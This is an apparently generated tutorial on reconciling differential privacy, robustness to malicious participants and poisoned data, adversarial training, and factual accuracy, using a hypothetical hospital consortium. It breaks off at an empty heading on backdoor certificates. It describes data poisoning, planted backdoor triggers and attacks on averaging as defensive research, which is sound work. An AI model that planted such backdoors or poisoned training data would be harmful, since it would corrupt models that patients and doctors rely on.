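# Combining privacy, robustness and factual accuracy in machine learning training

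## What each objective asks of training

Machine learning fits a program's internal numbers, its parameters, to data. Developers usually need more from the resulting model than good average performance. Suppose several hospitals train a language model together on their clinical notes. Patients want assurance that nobody can tell from the model whose notes it was trained on. The hospitals need training to work even if one of them sends wrong data, through a fault or on purpose, and they need the finished model to handle inputs deliberately altered to make it fail. Doctors need its statements about drugs to be true. Privacy, robustness and factual accuracy each have their own methods, most of which researchers developed separately.

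Protections that work separately often conflict when combined. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, examined five aims for AI systems, including privacy and robustness, and found documented cases of each one harming every other. Cresswell concludes that protections added later undermine the ones already in place. Because Cresswell looked for harm and set the helpful cases aside, the survey shows that conflicts are common but not how common. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warn that developers may be unable to maximise all the desirable attributes at once, and advise evaluating them together. Some conflicts also depend on the settings. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization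 under Byzantine Robustness*, proved that adding privacy noise makes a model trained among malicious participants generalise worse to new data when the noise is small, and better once the noise is large.

To see where the conflicts come from, it helps to have a single training step in view. A loss function scores how wrong the model is on a record. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a change of parameters would raise the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training procedure, draws a random batch of records, computes a gradient gᵢ for each, and moves the parameters θ a little way against the average:

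θ ← θ − η · average(gᵢ)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. Nearly every method below alters some piece of that line: the records that go in, the size of each gᵢ, the averaging, or the loss itself. Two methods that alter the same piece can easily get in each other's way.

### Privacy

A trained model can reveal its training data even if nobody publishes the data. The simplest attack is membership inference, in which an attacker checks how the model behaves on a record and guesses whether the record was in the training set. An unusually low loss is a typical sign that it was. If the training set consists of records of people with a particular illness, correctly guessing that someone's record was in it reveals that they have the illness.

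Developers can run such attacks against their own model, but a failed attack proves little, since a stronger one might succeed. Differential privacy (DP) is a guarantee against all attackers at once. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

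*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) applied this definition to neural networks, with M as the whole training run and the trained model as its output. The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget. With ε = 0.1, one record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of about 1.1. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 10 it is about 22,000.

The δ is an allowance for outright failure, and it has to be tiny. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a procedure that picks one person at random out of n and publishes that person's full record. This procedure satisfies the definition whenever δ exceeds 1/n. In the worst case, the expected number of exposed records is δ times n, so δ = 10⁻⁵ would permit ten expected exposures in a dataset of a million records.

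The inequality limits membership inference. Let S be the set of models for which the attacker would answer "yes, this record was in the training data". Then the rate of correct yeses is at most e^ε times the rate of false alarms, plus δ. At ε = 1, an attacker who tolerates 1% false alarms catches at most about 2.7% of true members. At ε = 10, the bound rules out almost nothing. Karmitsa and colleagues report that analysts keep ε below 1 for simple statistics but often relax it to 10 in deep learning. A model trained at ε = 10 may well resist the attacks people actually run, but the evidence for that comes from testing those attacks, and the formal guarantee adds very little.

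The unit of privacy is the choice of what counts as "one record", such as a sentence, a document, or everything one patient contributed. Definitions also differ on whether neighbouring datasets are related by adding or removing a record, or by replacing one. A replacement amounts to a removal plus an addition, so the same ε is roughly twice as strong a guarantee when neighbours are defined by replacement.

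If the unit is a clinical note and a patient has ten notes in the data, the patient's protection is weaker than the stated ε. Group privacy gives the exact price. Apply the inequality once to get from D to a neighbour, then again from that neighbour to the next, and so on through k changed records. Each application multiplies the earlier δ terms by another e^ε, and they add up to a geometric series. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) gives this derivation, and Manurangsi (2021), in *Tight Bounds for Differentially Private Anonymized Histograms*, states the result in closed form:

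P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^(kε) · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

For ten notes with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the factor becomes about 22,000 and the δ term grows to 0.13, which is no meaningful protection. With ε = 0.1, the factor is 2.7 and the δ term is 0.00016, which is reasonable protection. Karmitsa and colleagues quote a looser version whose δ term is k·e^(kε)·δ. At ε = 1 that term is 2.2, so the bound is uninformative, because a probability can never exceed 1. The formula doesn't depend on who wrote the k records, so it also applies when an attacker planted them.

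### DP-SGD

A developer could train normally and add noise to the finished parameters. Abadi and colleagues rejected this because nobody has a useful bound on how far one record can shift the final parameters of a neural network, and noise sized for the worst case would ruin the model. They put the protection inside each training step instead. Their method, DP-SGD, runs as follows:

1. Sample a batch by picking each record independently, so that it has L records on average.
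2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each record separately.
3. Clip each gradient to length at most C: replace gᵢ with gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖).
4. Sum the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by L.
5. Move θ against the result.

Suppose C = 1 and L = 100. A gradient of length 0.5 passes unchanged. A gradient of length 50 would move the average by 0.5 without clipping, but moves it by only 0.01 with clipping. With σ = 1, the noise in each coordinate of the average also has standard deviation 0.01. The noise is therefore as large as the most any one record can move the average, so an observer can't reliably tell whether that record contributed.

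DP-SGD's privacy proof depends on clipping the gradients for each record before combining them. Many developers clip gradients for stability, but they clip the average, and one very large gradient can still determine its direction. Ten years later, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses the same clipping and noise in the same order.

Each of the thousands of steps in a training run uses some of the privacy budget. Adding up the per-step ε values would give a total too large to be useful, so an "accountant" computes a tighter bound on the cumulative loss. Abadi and colleagues give an example with 1% of the data per batch, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps. The best general theorem available at the time gave ε ≈ 9.34 for this run, while their accountant gave ε ≈ 1.26. A quoted ε is therefore an upper bound on leakage, and part of it can come from looseness in the proof.

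Two further properties of DP matter when it is combined with other methods. First, post-processing the trained model doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the private data again. Second, the guarantee holds against a strong attacker. Abadi and colleagues allow for one who knows the training procedure, has the parameters, and controls some or even all of the other training records, so poisoned records don't void the guarantee for an honest one.

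### Who adds the noise

In DP-SGD as described, a trusted server holds all the raw gradients and adds the noise, an arrangement called central DP. If participants don't trust the server, each can add noise before sending anything, which is called local privacy. OpenDP's *The Local Model* notes that with local privacy the server itself can be the adversary. Boudou and colleagues assume a milder threat, an "honest-but-curious" server that follows the protocol but may try to infer private information from what it receives.

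The oldest local method is randomised response, a survey technique. Respondents flip a coin before answering whether they ever cheated on an exam. They answer truthfully if it lands heads, and otherwise flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A cheater answers "yes" with probability 0.75 and a non-cheater with probability 0.25. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. The surveyor can still estimate the overall rate of cheating by correcting for the coin flips.

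Local privacy greatly reduces accuracy. Suppose 10,000 people each hold one number and a server needs to compute their average. A trusted server can add noise of size s once to the sum, which gives the average an error of s/10,000. If each person instead adds independent noise of size s, the errors partly cancel and the average has an error of s/100. Each person gets the same privacy guarantee, but the error is a hundred times larger. In general, local noise makes the error larger by a factor of the square root of the number of participants.

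### Malicious participants

In each step of distributed training, a server sends the current parameters to n participants. Each participant computes a gradient on its own data and sends it back. The server then combines the gradients, usually by averaging them, and updates the model.

Some participants may send anything, whether through malice or broken hardware. The technical literature calls them Byzantine. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes the worst case, in which these participants know the server's combining rule and what everyone else has sent, and collude. Under that assumption, it proves that a single malicious participant can defeat averaging or any other weighted sum that gives everyone some weight.

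A one-dimensional example shows why. Nine honest participants send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, and a tenth sends 1,000. The honest average is 1.0, but the average of all ten is 100.9. The attacker doesn't need such an extreme number, and can make the average equal any target U by sending 10U − 9. For example, sending −19 gives an average of −1, so the model takes a step of normal size in exactly the wrong direction.

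The median, the middle value after sorting, resists both attacks. With ten values, it is the mean of the fifth and sixth, here 1.0. It is still 1.0 if the 1,000 becomes −19 or a billion. Blanchard and colleagues note that, in general, the median lies between two honest values as long as honest participants are a majority.

An aggregate that lies between honest values can still have the wrong sign. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest gradients, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two malicious ones, −4 and −2. The honest average is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1, which is one of the honest values. The attack works because the honest gradients differ from one another by more than the size of their average.

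A robust aggregation rule combines updates in a way that limits what a minority of malicious participants can do, and in the modern definition that limit depends on how much the honest updates differ. Boudou and colleagues call a rule F (f, κ)-robust if, for any n updates and any group of n − f among them, the squared distance between F's output and that group's average is at most κ times the group's spread. (For vectors, the spread is the variance in the direction where it is largest.) The server doesn't need to know who the f malicious participants are, because the bound holds for every group of n − f, including the honest one. In the *Fall of Empires* example, the squared error is 0.04 and the honest variance is about 0.027, so κ has to be at least 1.5. Anything that spreads the honest updates out, including local privacy noise, loosens the bound.

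### Poisoned data and adversarial examples

Robustness covers two kinds of attack, poisoning and adversarial examples. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters training records to change what the model learns. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish this from model poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the parameters or, like the malicious participant above, sends bad updates. Adversarial examples are used after training. The attacker alters an input slightly so that the model gets it wrong, as when researchers got vision systems to read stop signs as speed limit signs. Backdoor attacks need both stages, because the attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training data and shows the same pattern to the model after training.

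Clean training data does not protect a model against adversarial examples. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 input values by a weight of size 0.01, some positive and some negative, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. An input that scores 0.3 gets a "yes". Shifting each value by 0.05 in the direction that lowers the score makes no noticeable difference to any single value, but together the shifts reduce the total by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5, to −0.2, and the answer changes to "no".

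Adversarial training is the main defence. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of how defences affect risks they were not built for, give its objective. Writing r for the alteration, ρ for its largest permitted size and ℓ for the loss, it is

min over θ of the average over training records (x, y) of [ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ(f_θ(x + r), y) ]

The inner maximum represents the attacker: it is the permitted alteration that increases the loss most while the parameters are held fixed. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered input with its correct label. In practice each training step alternates between the two, which requires much more computation. Training this way also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered inputs.

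### Factual accuracy

A hallucination is false information that a language model generates. Factual accuracy is the degree to which the model's factual statements are true. Errors count equally whatever their source, whether the model repeats a lie from its training text or makes up a dosage.

Ordinary language-model training doesn't optimise for factual accuracy. The loss measures how well the model predicts the next piece of its training text, so learning a falsehood that appears in the text lowers the loss just as learning a truth does. A model can avoid stating anything false by declining every question, but then it is useless, and if it always answers, it will sometimes be guessing. Cresswell points to evidence that fine-tuning a model to hallucinate less can make it worse at abstaining when it is uncertain.

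Factual accuracy places a different requirement on training than privacy or robustness does. A document that states a fact must change the parameters enough for the model to reproduce that fact when asked.

### The influence of a single record

That contrast suggests that the objectives share a concern with how much one record changes the trained model. Duddu and colleagues use a direct measure of this for classifiers, which are models that assign labels. The memorisation of record i is the probability that a model trained with the record labels it correctly, minus the same probability for a model trained without it, with each probability taken over many training runs. A value near 1 means the model labels the record correctly only because it trained on it.

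Differential privacy (DP) limits how much a single training record can raise a model's chance of being right. If the model would be right with probability p without the record, it can be right with probability at most e^ε · p + δ with it. Suppose exactly one record states an obscure fact, and a model that never saw it would guess correctly 1% of the time. At ε = 1, training on the record can raise that to at most about 2.7%. If five records state the fact, the group privacy factor is e^5, or about 148, so the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the model. Record-level DP is therefore compatible with learning common facts but close to incompatible with learning facts that occur once.

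Robust methods limit the influence of hostile records, but they cannot detect intent. Duddu and colleagues describe a family of defences that treats poisoned records as outliers and removes them. Rare honest records are outliers too, and a classifier needs to memorise some of them to be accurate on unusual cases. Adversarial training can instead increase the influence of individual records. Cresswell reports that Song and colleagues tested six defences against adversarial examples and all six made membership inference more successful. A plausible reason is that the model has to be right in a whole neighbourhood around each training record, so each record shapes more of the model's behaviour.

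This is an organising idea that still has to be tested against experiments on combined methods. Duddu and colleagues conjecture that memorisation and overfitting cause these side effects. They used the conjecture to predict two interactions that nobody had examined, and their experiments confirmed both. However, they studied classifiers, so it is an extrapolation to say that a language model's grasp of a rare fact depends on single records in the same way. The idea also does not apply to a falsehood repeated in a thousand documents, because no single document matters much.

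## Checking a planned combination for conflicts before training

A developer can find some conflicts before training by checking how one method affects another, and others by doing arithmetic on the requirements alone. Both checks need written requirements, because whether two methods are compatible can depend on the specification. Cresswell advises practitioners to list the aims that matter before building a model, work with its users and the people it affects to rank them, and choose a metric for each. If two aims conflict, the ranking helps decide which to prioritize.

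### The specification

The running example is a hypothetical consortium of forty hospitals, each holding 5,000 clinical notes. The hospitals jointly fine-tune an existing language model (continue training it on their own data) to answer clinical questions, adjusting one million of its parameters. Up to four of the hospitals may be malicious.

The consortium has to choose a unit of privacy. If the unit is the note, a patient with ten notes gets a guarantee with ten times the stated ε, and the four malicious hospitals control 20,000 of the 200,000 units. If it is the hospital, they control 4 of 40, but the guarantee then allows the model to learn only a little from any one hospital. The patient is the natural choice, but the same person may have notes at two hospitals, and the hospitals would have to discover this without exchanging names. Suppose the consortium starts with the note, which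 is easiest to count, and records the weaker guarantee for a patient with ten notes.

The specification should also state whether the hospitals trust the server with their raw updates. If they don't, they have to add the noise locally, which makes the error in the average √40, or about 6.3, times larger than if the server added it. The specification should include the number of parameters too, because noise is added to every one. At σ = 1, noise on a million parameters has a total length of about 1,000 times the clipping length C, which affects any robust rule that compares updates by distance.

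"Up to four malicious hospitals" also needs a definition of what those hospitals can do, because a hospital that sends arbitrary updates is a different problem from one that plants false notes in its own files and then follows the protocol. Hostile inputs need a similar definition. For images, the attacker's limit can be a single number, the ρ of adversarial training, but for typed questions it is more like a list, which might include misspelt drug names, reworded questions and irrelevant text pasted in to mislead the model.

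Finally, the consortium lists the facts the model must know and the source of each. This list can expose a conflict that no training method will fix. If each note is protected at ε = 1, for example, the model can hardly learn an obscure fact that appears in only one note. If the list includes such a fact, the consortium must drop the requirement, accept a weaker guarantee for that note, or take the fact from a public drug reference, which needs no protection.

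### Placing defences at different stages

Once the requirements are fixed, the developer can compare the methods. A simple but unreliable rule predicts that two defences conflict only if they act at the same stage: before training, by changing the data; during training, by changing the loss or the updates; or after training, by changing the finished model, its inputs or its outputs. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, credit this rule to Yaghini and colleagues and show that defences at different stages can conflict and defences at the same stage can be compatible.

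The clearest failures they found involve watermarks. A developer can deliberately plant a backdoor in a model to prove ownership later. The team stamped a white square on 10% of their training images of clothing, and the trained model gave the intended label to 99.9% of stamped test images. They then applied a poisoning defence that fine-tunes the model's last layers on clean images. The watermark's success rate fell to about 10%, which is chance level with ten types of clothing. The simple rule would allow this pair because the two methods act at different stages, but the defence removes backdoors and cannot distinguish the owner's from an attacker's.

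The rule also rejects some pairs that work. The same researchers put two watermarks into one training set, one to identify copies of the model and one to reveal unauthorised use of the data, and both remained almost perfectly detectable.

### DEF\CON

To replace the simple rule, Duddu and colleagues designed a flowchart called DEF\CON. It assumes that conflicts have two causes. A later defence may remove a weakness that an earlier one relies on, as in the watermark example, or it may overwrite the changes that the earlier one made. For a given order of two defences, the steps are:

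1. Check whether both act at the same stage. If they do, go to step 2, and otherwise to step 3.
2. Check whether the later defence changes the whole model or every training record. If it does, predict a conflict, because it will overwrite the earlier one. If it changes only particular records or answers, or nothing at all, predict no conflict.
3. Check whether the earlier defence relies on a weakness, as a watermark relies on the model's susceptibility to backdoors. If it doesn't, predict no conflict. If it does, go to step 4.
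4. Check whether the later defence reduces that weakness, either on purpose or as a side effect. If it does, predict a conflict, and otherwise none.

For three or more defences, the developer runs the flowchart on pairs and tries every order within a stage.

The researchers tested the predictions on two sets of pairs of defences. For eight pairs, earlier publications had already shown whether the defences conflict. For 30 new pairs, the researchers trained image classifiers on two datasets, one of clothing and one of faces, and averaged the results of five runs. They counted a pair as conflicting if either defence did worse on either dataset than it had alone. The score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of compatible pairs and the share of conflicting pairs that the method classifies correctly. Random guessing scores 50%.

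| Test set | Simple stage rule | DEF\CON |
|---|---|---|
| 8 pairs from earlier publications | 40% | 90% |
| 30 new pairs | 36% | 81%, or 86% after retuning |

DEF\CON initially approved all 22 compatible new pairs and caught five of the eight conflicting ones, a balanced accuracy of 81%. The researchers then searched for better settings for the conflicting pairs and found some that worked for one of the three DEF\CON had approved. Counting that pair as compatible raises the figure to 86%. The simple rule caught no conflicts in either set.

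DEF\CON clearly beats the simple rule, but the test provides little evidence about combining privacy with robustness. Every conflict it caught, in both sets, involved a watermark. None of the 38 pairs combined differential privacy with a defence against poisoning or adversarial examples. The researchers also left out all ten pairs in which both defences act during training, including DP-SGD with adversarial training, because combining those means modifying them or using an unusual training schedule. As a result, no experiment tested the prediction in step 2 that a later defence will overwrite an earlier one.

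One of the conflicts that DEF\CON misses is between adversarial training and pruning, which deletes parameters to remove backdoors. When the researchers pruned adversarially trained models, accuracy on adversarial examples fell from 77% to 46% for clothing and from 37% to zero for faces. DEF\CON misses this conflict because it checks for overwriting only within a stage, and pruning comes after training. The researchers suspect that the parameters that store backdoors overlap with those that provide robustness. No setting they tried removed the conflict.

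Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Landseer*, object that DEF\CON predicts conflicts without measuring them, and mainly for pairs of defences. They used their own system to run more than 700 combinations, built from 11 defences, on an image classifier, and found that the outcome can depend on the order of defences within a stage. They also describe a separate, more basic check that a developer can do on paper, which is whether one tool's output can be used as the next tool's input. For example, a filter that only labels outliers needs an extra step that uses the labels to produce a cleaned dataset.

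### Overwriting in language models

*Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the best available test of overwriting in language models. The researchers applied pairs of defences, one after the other, to six models with one to eight billion parameters. Two of the defences train the model to refuse harmful requests, two reduce stereotyping, and two are "unlearning" methods, which make a model forget specified training content. All six change an existing model, so a developer following step 2 of DEF\CON would expect almost every pair to conflict. Only 57 of the 144 ordered pairs did, even though the researchers counted any loss of the earlier protection as a conflict as long as the later defence achieved its own aim.

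Whether a pair of methods conflicted depended on details that DEF\CON doesn't consider. On the smallest Llama model, one unlearning method reversed 31% of the improvement from earlier safety training. When the unlearning came first, the safety training slightly strengthened it. Another unlearning method reversed 70% of the safety improvement on a small Gemma model but increased it on a larger one. A flowchart that classifies methods by type gives the same answer for both models. However, each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

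The study does provide evidence that a later defence can overwrite an earlier one. In 11 selected cases, the researchers identified directions in the model's internal activations that affect the risk in question, and measured how each defence moved the activations along them. The later defence pushed the activations back against the earlier change in all eight cases where the earlier protection weakened, and in none of the other three. The researchers then penalised such reversals while training the later defence in six of the conflicts. The earlier protection no longer weakened in any of them, and the later defence kept at least about 97% of its benefit. A predicted overwriting conflict is therefore a reason to change the training procedure before giving up on the pair. It is unknown whether the same remedy works for differential privacy, since unlearning carries no comparable guarantee.

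### Side effects on other risks

DEF\CON mostly compares defences with each other, but a defence can also raise a risk that has no defence in place. The earlier survey by Duddu and colleagues offers a way to predict this, based on their conjecture that overfitting (doing much better on training data than on new data) and memorisation cause such side effects. They list factors that influence the two, such as the amount of training data and the size of the model, and record how each factor correlates with the success of each defence and each attack. They predict that a defence will help an attack if a factor correlates with the success of both in the same direction, and hinder it if the directions are opposite.

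This check takes considerable judgement, as the example of adversarial training and membership inference shows. Six factors affect both. More training data, for instance, makes adversarial training work better and membership inference work worse, which suggests that the defence lowers the risk of membership inference. Three other factors suggest the same: how many rare classes the data contains, how much the model relies on stable features, and how far training records lie from the model's decision boundary. Only two factors, model size and the difference between the model's behaviour on training records and on other records, suggest that the risk rises. Experiments show that it does rise, so going with the majority of factors gives the wrong answer. The survey's guideline gives the right answer by having an expert pick the dominant factor, here the difference in behaviour, which membership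 inference exploits. This explanation is sensible, but an expert who already knows the answer can always find a factor that fits it.

The guideline gives no confident prediction for differential privacy and poisoning because they share too few factors. The survey's findings on outlier removal are more useful to the consortium. When a developer removes the most heavily memorised records and retrains, the model memorises others, which become easier targets for membership inference. A filter for poisoned notes could therefore shift the privacy risk from some patients to others.

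Cresswell's review lists only negative interactions, so looking up any pair of aims there produces a warning, and the warning alone is not very informative. The mechanisms it describes are still useful because they suggest what to test. For example, DP-SGD clips large gradients, which under-represented groups tend to produce, so the model learns relatively less from those groups. The hospitals would therefore benefit from measuring accuracy separately for patients with uncommon conditions.

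### The hospital plan on paper

Suppose the consortium plans to filter out suspicious notes and train a model with DP-SGD, robust aggregation and adversarial training. It would then tune the model on a public drug reference and give it relevant documents when a doctor asks a question. DEF\CON has no entries for robust aggregation, factual tuning or supplied documents, so the table below classifies them by what they change.

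| Earlier method | Later method | DEF\CON's prediction | What the prediction leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering notes | DP-SGD | No conflict | The filter itself can weaken the privacy guarantee |
| DP-SGD | Adversarial training | Conflict | A developer can merge the two into one training step |
| Privacy noise | Robust aggregation | Conflict | The answer depends on who adds the noise |
| DP-SGD | Tuning on a public drug reference | Conflict | Later training on public text cannot weaken the privacy guarantee |
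| Adversarial training | Tuning on a public drug reference | Conflict | The size of the loss, if any |
| Tuning on a public drug reference | Supplying documents with the question | No conflict | The documents may be private or poisoned |

The most dangerous entry is the one that approves filtering followed by DP-SGD. Duddu and colleagues state that changes to the data before private training use none of the privacy budget. This is true of a filter that assesses each note separately, but many filters compare each note with the rest. If adding one note can change such a filter's decision about nine others, two datasets that differ in one note before filtering can differ in ten afterwards. If DP-SGD provides ε = 1 for a difference of one note, the whole procedure then provides only ε = 10.

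Despite the predicted conflict, tuning on the drug reference after DP-SGD training on the notes leaves the privacy guarantee intact, by the post-processing property, though it may well overwrite what the model learned from the notes. The opposite order is riskier for accuracy, because noisy private training could damage the drug facts that the model has just learned. The predicted conflict between adversarial training and later tuning should be taken seriously, because robustness has no post-processing property and the tuning can weaken it.

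The flowchart doesn't include trust assumptions, so DEF\CON predicts a conflict whether or not the hospitals trust the server. A trusted server can combine the raw updates with a robust rule and add noise afterwards, so the noise doesn't affect the rule. But if the hospitals don't trust the server, every update arrives already noisy, which loosens the rule's bound on what the four malicious hospitals can do.

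DEF\CON also ignores the privacy budget. It gives the same answer at ε = 0.1 as at ε = 100, although whether noise helps or harms can depend on the amount, as in the proof by Boudou and colleagues. Its experiments could not have revealed a weakened privacy guarantee either, because they measured privacy by the calculated ε, which comes from the DP-SGD settings and stays the same whatever the other defence does to the model.

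DEF\CON does not check factual accuracy. It evaluates each defence by that defence's own metric and leaves out the model's general usefulness, so every defence in the plan could keep working while the model gives wrong doses. The consortium has already dealt on paper with facts that appear in a single note. It will also have to measure whether the model can still learn a dose that appears in 500 notes, at the chosen ε and with the robust rule in place, perhaps using software like *Amulet* (2025), a library for testing how defences affect other risks.

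## Differential privacy and poisoned data when the server is trusted

Suppose the forty hospitals trust the server with their notes, so that it can run DP-SGD on the raw gradients and add noise only once. Privacy and resistance to poisoning then support each other, whereas a robust rule can be weakened if each hospital adds its own noise. Dwork and Lei noticed in 2009 that private and robust algorithms both have to give nearly the same result when a few of their inputs change. In *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023) credit them with showing that private algorithms are robust to a few bad records and that a general method can turn a robust algorithm into a private one. How much either result helps depends on the privacy budget and the number of poisoned records.

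### How many poisoned records a privacy budget covers

The guarantee against poisoning comes from group privacy. Let p be the probability that training on the honest records alone produces a model that does what the attacker wants, such as recommending ten times the correct dose of a drug. After the attacker adds k records, the probability of producing such a model is at most e^(kε) · p, plus the δ term of the group privacy formula.

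At ε = 0.1, ten poisoned notes give the same factor of about 2.7 as one patient's ten notes. If p is 1% and δ is 10⁻⁵, they can raise the probability only to about 2.7%, so the protection is real. At ε = 8, a value within the range common in deep learning, a single poisoned note gives a factor of about 2,980. The bound then exceeds 100% once p is above 0.034%, so it guarantees almost no protection.

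The factor stays below 10 only if k is below 2.3/ε. That allows 23 records at ε = 0.1, two at ε = 1 and none at ε = 8. Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, points out that group privacy covers a fixed number of changed records, on the order of 1/ε, while robust estimators usually tolerate a fixed fraction of the dataset. Collecting more honest notes therefore doesn't increase the number of poisoned ones that a given ε covers. An attacker who plants a false dose in 500 notes far exceeds all three limits.

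The unit of privacy therefore matters a great deal to the consortium. If the unit is a note, the four malicious hospitals hold k = 20,000 units, and the exponent kε is 2,000 even at ε = 0.1. If the unit is a hospital, k is 4, and the factor e^(kε) is about 1.5 at ε = 0.1 and 55 at ε = 1.

The bound becomes much stronger when p is extremely small. If an algorithm fails once in a billion runs on clean data, then at ε = 1 it fails at most about once in 45,000 runs with ten poisoned records. Georgiev and Hopkins extended this in 2022 by showing that a private algorithm with a small enough failure probability withstands corruption of a constant fraction of its data. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues note in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (2024) that most existing private estimators that run in reasonable time don't have such small failure probabilities. The difficulty is worse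 for neural networks, because nobody can train a billion models to measure how often training fails.

### From a robust estimate to a private one

Dwork and Lei's method for the opposite direction is propose-test-release. The algorithm proposes a limit on how far one record can move the robust estimate. It then runs a noisy test of whether the dataset is far enough from any dataset that would break the limit. If the test succeeds, the algorithm releases the estimate with noise scaled to the limit. Otherwise, it releases nothing. According to Asi and colleagues, the resulting error is larger than necessary by a factor of about 1/ε.

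Asi and colleagues and Hopkins and colleagues independently found a better construction. It needs to know only what the robust estimator would output on each possible dataset. In the version by Hopkins and colleagues, the steps are:

1. Choose a robust estimator and a tolerance, which is the error it would have at some chosen level of corruption.
2. Give each candidate answer a score: the smallest number of records that someone would have to change for the robust estimator's output to come within the tolerance of that candidate.
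3. Pick a candidate at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε · score).

Suppose eleven patients have the lab values 1 through 11, one value each. The robust estimator is the median, which is 6, the candidates are the whole numbers from 1 to 11, and the tolerance is zero. Moving the median to 7 takes one change, such as raising the 1 to a 7, so 7 scores 1. The candidate 8 scores 2, and 11 scores 5. With ε = 1 in the formula, each extra point of score divides the probability by 2.7. The procedure outputs 6 with probability 46%, and a number from 5 to 7 with probability 80%.

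The procedure is private because changing one patient's record changes every score by at most 1. Each candidate's weight then changes by a factor of at most e^ε, and so does the sum of the weights, so each candidate's probability changes by a factor of at most e^(2ε). The privacy guarantee is therefore 2ε, or 2 in this example.

The procedure is accurate because a candidate with a low score must be near the truth. A low score means that the robust estimator reaches the candidate after only a few changes to the data, and a few changes cannot move a robust estimator far. Each bad candidate is unlikely, but there may be many of them. If the candidates in the example run up to 1,000, each of the 989 extra ones scores 6, because changing six of the eleven records can put the median anywhere. Their combined probability is high enough that the procedure outputs a number above 11 more than half the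 time. More data solves this, because with 101 patients a candidate beyond the data would score 51 and practically never appear.

The same competition between scores and the number of candidates determines how many records a harder problem needs. For the mean of a bell-shaped distribution in d dimensions, with each coordinate's standard deviation equal to 1, Hopkins and colleagues show that the number of records has to be on the order of

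d/α² + d/(αε) + d · log(R)/ε

where α is the permitted error and R is a limit on the size of the mean, known in advance. (This leaves out constants and a term for the failure probability.) The first term is the cost without privacy. With d = 10, α = 0.1 and R = 1,000, the three terms are 1,000, 100 and 69 at ε = 1, so privacy adds about 17%. At ε = 0.1 they are 1,000, 1,000 and 691, and privacy nearly triples the number.

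In general, computing the scores means searching through an enormous number of possible datasets. Hopkins and colleagues found versions of the method that run in polynomial time for some important problems, including estimating the mean and covariance of a bell-shaped distribution. These versions also tolerate a nearly optimal fraction of corrupted records, so a single algorithm provides both privacy and robustness. They also found a problem for which a black-box analysis of the estimator requires more records than one that uses its inner workings.

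The construction works much better for statistics with few dimensions than for neural networks. For the consortium's one million adjustable parameters, a tolerance of 10% corruption and ε = 1, the general theorem requires about seven million records, and the hospitals have 200,000. They would also need a robust estimator for the network's parameters with a known error at every level of corruption, which nobody has. The hospitals could use the method to publish an average lab value, but not to train the model.

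### Why robustness alone is not privacy

Asi and colleagues proved that privacy and robustness are about equally hard when estimating a single number in a known range. The smallest error that any ε-private estimator can guarantee is within a constant factor of the smallest error that any estimator can guarantee when an attacker corrupts about log(n)/ε of the n records. The result assumes very small failure probabilities, and in d dimensions the two errors can differ by a factor of about d.

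With 10,000 records, ε = 1 corresponds to about nine corrupted records and ε = 0.1 to about 92, again up to a constant. By comparison, four malicious hospitals out of forty hold 1,000 records, or 10% of the data. The equivalence therefore links ordinary privacy budgets to very mild poisoning. It also compares the best possible errors, so it does not make any particular robust estimator private.

*Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (Kothari, Manurangsi and Velingker, 2021) gives two reasons why a robust estimator may fail to be private. One is that robustness guarantees depend on assumptions about the data, typically that the honest records come from a well-behaved distribution, while privacy has to hold for every dataset. Suppose 51 patients have the value 0 and 50 have the value 100. The median is 0, but if one patient's value changes from 0 to 100, the median jumps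 to 100. A robustness analysis can exclude this dataset as unrealistic, but a privacy guarantee must still protect the patients in it.

The other reason is that privacy also has to limit the effect of ordinary records. In the example with lab values from 1 to 11, removing the patient with the value 11 moves the median from 6 to 5.5. The error is negligible, but anyone who knows the other ten values can tell from the median whether that patient was in the data. Privacy requires the probability of every possible output to change little when one record is removed, which a procedure without randomness can achieve only by ignoring the data.

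Kothari and colleagues fill both gaps for a class of robust estimators by modifying them to be stable on every dataset and then adding noise. Their algorithm tolerates a constant fraction of outliers, but for a bell-shaped distribution, the number of records it needs grows with the eighth power of the dimension. Hopkins and colleagues reduced this growth to roughly the square of the dimension.

### Certificates against backdoors

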